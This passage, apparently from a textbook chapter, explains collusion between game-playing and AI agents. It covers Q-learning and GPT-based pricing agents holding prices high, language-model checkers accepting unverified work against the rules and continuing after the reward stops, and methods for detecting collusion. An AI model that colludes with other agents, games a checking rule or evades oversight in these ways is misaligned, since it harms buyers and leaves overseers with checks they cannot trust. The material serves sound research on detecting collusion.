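The partners also do better when each sees only part of the plan. In the envelope scheme for fixed teams, both partners could read both sheets without harm. Here, if both learned that the mediator had told both to give way, each would insist. The mediator could safely announce only a plan in which exactly one partner insists, for a total of 9.

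Unequal payoffs are harmless if every change of action that affects one partner's payoff also changes the team's total in a fixed positive proportion. For example, two players who agree to split all their winnings 70 to 30 both want those winnings to be as large as possible. The best joint plan is then the same as for a fixed team, and no harder to find. Without this alignment, finding any co-opetition equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game, and finding the best one for the team is NP-hard.

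By the same reasoning, some alliances can enforce themselves. In Odd One Out, two players could use a secret shared coin to decide who shows heads and who shows tails. The third player must match one of them, so the other wins. The allies average 1/2 each, and the third player gets nothing. If the third player flips a fair coin, an ally who disobeys averages only 1/6.

In Matching, the allies could use the secret coin to decide whether both play heads or both play tails. If the third player flips a fair coin, each ally averages 5/12 and the third player averages 1/6. An ally who departs from the secret coin's result averages 1/4. These figures follow from the rules of the two games. Hughes and colleagues did not test such an arrangement with learning agents.

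Once the allies share the signal, they need no contract against a third player who flips a fair coin, because disobeying the signal costs them money. But they must first choose each other, and any two of the three players in Odd One Out could set up the same scheme and take the whole prize. The choice of partner is therefore as open as in the majority game.

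## When cooperation between agents is collusion

Suppose two players in Odd One Out secretly share a coin, so that one of them always wins. With the same coin flips, they are allies if the rules allow partnerships and colluders if the rules require all three to play for themselves.

*Collusion* is cooperation between agents that harms a third party and violates the rules or intentions under which they act.

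The peasants in dou dizhu cooperate at the landlord's expense, but this isn't collusion because the rules make them partners. A landlord and a peasant who secretly agreed to split their winnings would be colluding. If the landlord bids 2 and wins without bombs, the landlord gains 4 and each peasant loses 2. The colluding pair gains 2 in total, all of it from the other peasant.

Poker players who secretly share their winnings meet all three conditions. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) distinguishes this from cheating, which it defines as using actions or information that the game does not permit. Two players who show each other their cards are cheating, but if they agree that each will raise whenever the other has raised, whatever they hold, they are colluding. The second raise makes it more expensive for others to stay in the hand,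 so the pair wins more pots. Each raise is legal, and only the combination gives the pair an unfair advantage.

Two sellers facing a buyer are a harder case. If they agree to fix a price, they meet all three conditions. But each might instead keep its price high because it has learned from experience that undercutting the other starts a price war. The buyer pays just as much, but the sellers never made an agreement. Competition policy typically targets only explicit agreements, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), so these sellers may not have broken any rule. Whether they have gone against anyone's intentions depends on whose intentions count, because lawmakers want sellers to compete, while a shopkeeper who buys pricing software may only want more profit.

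| Case | Joint conduct | Harm to a third party | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dou dizhu peasants | yes | yes | no |
| Poker players who secretly share winnings | yes | yes | yes |
| Sellers who agree on a price | yes | yes | yes |
| Sellers who each learn not to undercut | disputed | yes | disputed |
| The two bakers who each cut prices | no | yes | no |

Researchers define collusion differently. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reports a strict definition from earlier work that requires a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a benefit at someone else's expense. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, use a much broader definition that covers any learning programs that reach prices above the competitive level without being designed to. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI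 agent message board* uses the word for AI agents that shared answers in 2026 and so gained an advantage their developers did not intend.

### Where the team-game model fits

The team-game model suits poker well. Partners who split their winnings evenly have the same payoff, every chip they win comes from someone else at the table, and the third player can adapt to them. The poker values computed earlier for coordinated teams are therefore also estimates of what colluders could win.

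The two-against-one structure fits some auctions nearly as well. Suppose two bidders both value an item at v, and the higher bid wins. If they compete, both bid v and neither makes a profit. The auctioneer loses whatever they save by bidding less. Fish and colleagues ran such auctions with GPT-4 agents that could not talk to each other. Agents whose instructions mentioned that lower winning bids bring higher profits earned an average of 0.115v, while agents reminded that higher bids win more often earned only 0.006v.

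Sellers in an ordinary market fit less well. The pricing experiments below mostly use a market with two sellers, each of whom pays 1 per unit. If their prices are p₁ and p₂, the first seller's sales are

$$q_1=100\cdot\frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}.$$

The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing. If the sellers compete for a single period, the equilibrium price is 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. The next table follows from the formula.

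| Prices | Profits | Total units sold |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 each | 94 |
| One charges 1.47, the other 1.92 | 37 for the cheaper seller, 12 for the other | 91 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 each | 73 |

A seller who charges 1.47 while its rival charges 1.92 earns 37 instead of 34, and a seller who expects its rival to charge 1.47 does better to charge 1.47 too. The sellers therefore have both motives to defect in an alliance dilemma, greed and fear. Members of a fixed team would have neither, because their combined profit is highest when both charge 1.92. Better software can make this problem worse. Fisher (2025) mentions theoretical models in which firms with good forecasts are more likely to cheat on a cartel's price when they expect high demand.

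The market is also not zero-sum. When both prices rise from 1.47 to 1.92, the sellers together gain 23. The buyers lose about 39 by the standard measure for this kind of demand, because they pay more for what they still buy and make 21 fewer purchases.

The buyers in this market follow the formula and do not try to predict the sellers, so the sellers have no use for a secret random signal. In the three-coin game, teammates have to be unpredictable to the lone player, but sellers are better off with steady, visible prices because each needs to see that the other has not undercut it. A large buyer who could play the sellers off against each other would be more like the lone player. Some automated buyers may be even easier to exploit than ones that follow the formula. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research in which online platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together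 exploited biases in AI shopping agents.

### Pricing programs before language models

Economists first tested automated sellers with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of the profit it expects from each action in each situation. Calvano and colleagues let two of these programs compete in the market above. Each had 15 possible prices, ranging from just below 1.47 to just above 1.92, and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. That makes 15 × 15, or 225, situations and 3,375 table entries. After each period, a program updated one entry:

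$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

Here, s is the situation, a is the price the program chose, π is the profit it earned, and s′ is the situation that followed. δ, usually 0.95, sets how much future profits count. If α is 0.15, the new entry is 85% the old estimate and 15% what the program has just learned. The programs chose prices at random at first and gradually relied more on their tables.

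Calvano and colleagues measured the result by how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}.$$

In this market, Δ is 0 if each seller earns 22 and 1 if each earns 34. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, with 1,000 sessions for each. The average Δ was between 0.7 and 0.9.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Economists therefore look for a strategy that makes high prices worth keeping, which Calvano and colleagues, quoting the economist Joseph Harrington, call "a reward-punishment scheme". Their programs had learned such a scheme. When one seller cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the earlier level.

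The researchers also tested cases where punishment was impossible or had little effect. Programs with no memory cannot react to a price cut, and they made only modest extra profits. Programs that gave little weight to future profits had little to lose from punishment. With δ at 0.35, the profit gain dropped from over 80% to 16%, and the coarse grid of prices could account for up to 12 of those 16 points. This is good evidence that the usual high prices depended on the threat of retaliation.

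The programs learned slowly, which makes the experiment less realistic. With middling settings, they needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle down, which would take 97 years if the sellers changed their prices every hour. Firms could train their programs in a simulation instead, but the programs might then face rivals unlike those they had trained with.

Evidence from real markets suggests the concern is still justified. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews a study of German petrol stations, which found that profit margins rose in places with two competing stations after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software had just helped each station judge demand, a single adopter should have gained too. The review also cites evidence that prices can rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology, so a general price rise does not show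 that the sellers acted together.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without any special training. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in the same market and told each to maximise long-run profit. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, as well as its own earlier notes. The agents could not exchange messages, and their instructions did not mention collusion or that the rival was a program.

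The agents' prices rose above the competitive level within 300 periods. How far they rose depended on a few words in the instructions. One version repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, while the other reminded it that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Over 21 runs each, the first version led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. The reminder gave the agents no new information, because agents with either version said in all 20 trials that a lower price would sell more. The wording seems to have changed what they paid attention to.

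Fish and colleagues then tested whether agents kept prices up to avoid price wars. They reset runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The next price was 0.039 higher on average, about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. They also erased the agent's other notes each time, but that can't explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

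The evidence for punishment is weaker than in the Q-learning experiment. When a competitor's price fell by 1, an agent with the more profitable instructions cut its own price by an average of 0.10 in the next period, compared with 0.02 for the other agents. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with rewards and punishments, but ordinary competition can produce the same pattern. Under the demand formula, the most profitable reply to a price of 1.92 is about 1.66, and the most profitable reply to 1.47 is 1.47, so a seller with no interest in punishment would also charge less after a rival's cut.

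Newer models still price above the competitive level. In the August 2026 version of the paper, agents using GPT-5.2 earned an average profit of 27.19 each after 300 periods, which is 43% of the way from the competitive profit to the monopoly profit. The Q-learning programs got closer to the monopoly profit, but took hundreds of thousands of periods.

In that market, customers have preferences between the two products, so a seller that charges slightly more keeps most of its sales. Collusion should be harder if the products are identical and every customer buys from the cheapest seller, because a seller can take the whole market by charging a cent less. Standard learning programs usually end up at the competitive price in such a market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that language models could keep prices high there too, depending on how the researchers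 set them up. The paper avoids the term "algorithmic collusion" because "collusion" has a specific meaning in competition law.

Agents can also avoid competing by selling different things. *Institutional AI* describes an earlier experiment in which language models ran firms that could each supply several goods. The firms came to specialise in different goods, again without direct communication.

Most of these experiments have only two sellers, and both theory and laboratory tests with people suggest that collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments with three to eight AI agents that all paid a wholesale price of 10 and each tried to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns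 everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

Anthropic then removed the private channel and every other means of direct communication. The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed everyone's prices. Anthropic calls this collusion as well, but matching prices are weaker evidence than an explicit agreement, because competing sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price, just above 10. Anthropic does not report how far above 10 the agents' prices were, which one would need to know to distinguish collusion from competition.

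These results make it harder to apply the third condition, a breach of rules or intentions. Fish and colleagues imagine a merchant who doesn't want to collude and asks ChatGPT whether it would collude if it set the merchant's prices. They put this question to ChatGPT in 2024 and got the reply that it would not help with collusion. Several merchants could get the same assurance, use the same kind of model, and end up charging high prices together without any of them intending to.

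### When the incentive ends or a partner leaves

Once agents start colluding, an operator might try to stop them by removing the reward or replacing one of them. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested both with two language-model agents, Alice and Bob, that check each other's work.

In each episode, each agent looks for bugs in a short program and reports what it found. The two then exchange messages and decide whether to accept each other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only after reading its partner's complete log. But the logs are at least 2,000 characters long and a message can hold only 200, so an agent that follows the rules has to reject everything. The reward favours breaking them, because an agent earns 10 points for each verdict that correctly reflects whether its partner did the task properly, and partners usually do. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if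 both agents accept.

The experiment saved each pair's full history after its second collusive episode, which gave 15 histories for each of three models. It resumed the same history several times, with one change each time, so that differences between pairs could not affect the comparison. The table gives the share of the next four or five episodes that were collusive.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
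|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with a notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each acceptance costs 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, a new agent replaces one partner | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues, a new agent replaces one partner | 33% | 79% | 49% |
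| Reward continues, new agents replace both | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was necessary to start the collusion. Yet most pairs kept colluding after reading that the reward had stopped. The penalty did little unless a message explained what the agents had done wrong, and even then it worked well for only one model. The penalty may have been too small, since losing 10 points only cancels the reward for a correct verdict.

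Replacing one agent after the reward had stopped ended the collusive episodes, because the newcomer always rejected. But the agent that stayed kept accepting unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts for the three models, in the order of the table. If the reward continued, the newcomer often began to accept too. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs when one of the original agents stayed, compared with 2 of 15 when both were new. With Gemini, it returned in 13 of 15 runs compared with 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always returned to collusion, even when both agents were new. When the newcomer was a different model, collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs.

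The agents' memories sustained the collusion, and often part of a memory was enough. Cahyono separately deleted the past messages, the private reflections and the reasons for earlier verdicts. Collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part. In the ninth, GPT-6-Luna completely stopped colluding when it lost its past messages.

Removing Alice's reason to break the rule worked best, and it didn't require anyone to catch her first. In the last test, the message limit no longer applied, so the agents could send complete logs. Alice read the logs, and across the three models she accepted Bob's deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

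This last result also helps rule out that the agents were just repeating themselves, because an agent accepting out of habit would have accepted the faulty work. In another check, Cahyono cut the histories off before any collusion had begun, when the agents had mostly been rejecting, and changed the rule to allow acceptance based on a summary. In 88 of 90 cases, the agents accepted in their first verdict.

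The behavior that persisted may not have been collusion, because an agent that keeps accepting while its new partner rejects everything is no longer acting jointly with anyone. Cahyono suggests that the agent has come to believe that a summary is enough evidence, and that this belief does not depend on the partner. Cahyono cites research showing that collusion between Q-learning sellers, by contrast, tends to break down with a new rival, because each seller has adapted to the one it trained with. The Hanabi agents similarly did well only with their training partners.

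The harm is also indirect, because most of the work was correct. The person relying on the checks lost some protection against errors, rather than money as a buyer does under price fixing. Cahyono says that accepting a summary was a reasonable response to a rule nobody could follow. The results may therefore not carry over to price fixing, where agents have a lasting reason to collude. Cahyono piloted two market games but could not use them, because new agents did not start out competing, which left no clean baseline.

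### What two records reveal together

Someone who suspects collusion often has only a record of the moves. If the teammates in the three-coin game both copy the same secret coin, each one's record looks like fair coin flips on its own, but the two records always match.

*Mutual information* measures how much one player's move reveals about another's. If p(a, b) is the probability that the players choose a and b, and p(a) and p(b) are their separate probabilities, it is

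$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

If two players flip separate fair coins, each pair of sides has probability 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2. Every logarithm is then zero, so the mutual information is zero. If they share a coin, two heads and two tails each have probability 1/2. Each contributes ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼), or 1/2, for a total of one bit per round. One bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question, and here anyone who sees one player's side knows the other's. The mutual information is also one bit if the two always show opposite sides, as the allies in Odd One Out do.

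A short record can make honest players look like they are colluding. Two honest players have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten times in a row, but a club with 14 members has 91 possible pairs, so the chance that at least one honest pair does it is up to 9%. The chance that an honest pair in the club matches in all of 20 rounds is less than 1 in 10,000.

Colluders can also hide by cooperating less often. Suppose the pair uses the shared coin in a secret, random half of the rounds and flips separate coins in the rest. They match 75% of the time, and the mutual information falls to 0.19 bits per round. Their guaranteed payoff falls from 1/2 to 3/8, so they keep half the benefit of the shared coin while leaving less than a fifth of the evidence.

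Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, used mutual information between players' actions to look for collusion. The method could detect different degrees of collusion in repeated games of rock paper scissors. They also extended it to poker, where it is harder to apply because players move in turn and hold different cards.

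A simple comparison of moves can miss collusion that relies on hidden information. Suppose two players used the one-time pad from the red-and-black game in a game that forbade partnerships. The first player would announce "red" equally often whatever the second player guessed, so the mutual information between their moves would be zero. Yet the second player would name the right colour every time without having seen the card. An investigator would have to compare the guesses with the cards to notice anything wrong.

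### Who benefits from whose moves

Mutual information shows that two players' moves are related, but not whether anybody gained. Mazrooei and colleagues start from the gains instead. Their method needs a *value function*, which estimates how much each player can expect to win from any point in the game. Each time player k acts, the method records how much the estimate for every player j changes. Adding up these changes over a game gives k's impact on j:

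$$C(j,k)=\sum_{\text{moves by }k}\big[V_j(\text{after})-V_j(\text{before})\big].$$

The results form a *collusion table*. In an example from the paper, each column gives the impact of one player's moves.

| Impact on | A's moves | B's moves | C's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 | +2 |
| B | +8 | −6 | +2 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 |

A lost 3 points from its own moves, but B gained 8 from them. B lost 6 points from its own moves, but A gained 13 from them. The *total impact* score adds up the effects of a pair's moves on both its members, which is −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12 for A and B. The other two pairs score below zero. The *marginal impact* score measures how much better each player's moves were for their partner than for the third player. A's moves were 13 points better for B than for C, and B's were 20 points better for A than for C, for a score of 33.

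Mazrooei and colleagues tested the scores on a shortened three-player form of Texas hold'em. They had no suitable records of human colluders, so they created 14 artificial players, including a strong and a weak pair of colluders. Colluders played as if 90% of their partner's winnings also counted as their own. Every possible group of three played a million hands.

The population also included "accidental colluders", who always played as if they were colluding with whoever sat on a particular side of them. They had no partner who would deliberately help them in return, and they represent bad players whose mistakes happen to help someone.

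| Value function | Score | Ranks of the two colluding pairs out of 91 |
|---|---|---|
| Based on a strong player | total impact | 1 and 2 |
| Based on a strong player | marginal impact | 2 and 3 |
| Based on a weaker player | total impact | 1 and 4 |
| Based on a weaker player | marginal impact | 2 and 3 |

The weak colluders lost money overall, so a search for suspicious winners would have missed them. The method found them because it measures how players affect each other. It still identified both pairs when it used 100,000 hands per group instead of a million.

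The method could not reliably distinguish deliberate collusion from accidental collusion. All the other pairs near the top were accidental colluders. In the first row of the table, the weak colluders scored 38.6 and an accidental pair scored 37.5, a difference well within the margin of error of about 15. Mazrooei and colleagues present their method as a way to decide which players to investigate, not as proof against any of them.

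### Matching moves without collusion

Moves can also be related because the players are reacting to the same thing. Suppose the wholesale price of petrol is high on half of all days, and two stations each charge more on those days. Their prices always rise and fall together, even if neither station knows that the other exists, so the prices share one bit of mutual information per day, just like the moves of the players with the secret coin.

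An investigator who knows the wholesale price can look separately at days when it is high and days when it is low. Within each group, neither station's price varies, and the mutual information drops to zero. In general, the investigator would measure the information that remains once the shared circumstance C is known:

$$I(A;B\mid C)=\sum_c p(c)\,I(A;B\mid C=c).$$

But this correction can also hide real collusion. Suppose two bidders agree that one will win auctions on odd dates and the other on even dates. Once the investigator takes the date into account, each bidder's behaviour is fixed and the mutual information is zero, as it was for the petrol stations. But an honest station has a reason to charge more when wholesale prices rise, whereas the date gives an honest bidder no reason to stop bidding.

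For AI agents, the shared circumstance may be the model. When Anthropic asked 30 agents based on the same model to build a game, 18 chose the same name for their copy of the code. Several agents in a writing workshop gave their first stories the same title, although they had no guidance on the subject. Two sellers using the same model might choose the same high price without either responding to the other. If both sellers always use the model, an investigator can't check for its effect by comparing days with and without it, as they could with the wholesale price.

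A better test is to change something for one agent and see how the other responds. If a researcher makes one seller cut its price and the other later helps to bring both prices back up, the second seller's behaviour depends on the first's. If the second ignores the cut, the two may have set their prices independently. Researchers can run this test repeatedly in a simulation by resetting it, but an outsider who has only last year's prices cannot run it.

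Researchers with access to the models can also look for collusion in their internal activity. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) reports that colluding agents share a pattern of internal activity that the other agents lack. It introduces a detection method, J-PACT, for groups in which every agent has the same model and role, so a pair can't stand out just because its members share a model. Unlike earlier detectors, J-PACT does not need examples already labelled as collusion.

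On one set of tests, J-PACT kept 85% of the labelled detectors' advantage over guessing. For example, if a labelled detector ranked a colluding case above an innocent one 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, J-PACT would do so 84% of the time. It can also divide a group into colluders and others, but it can't identify which part is which. In these tests, some agents had private instructions to collude. Sellers that drift into high prices without such instructions, like those of Fish and colleagues, might not show the same pattern.
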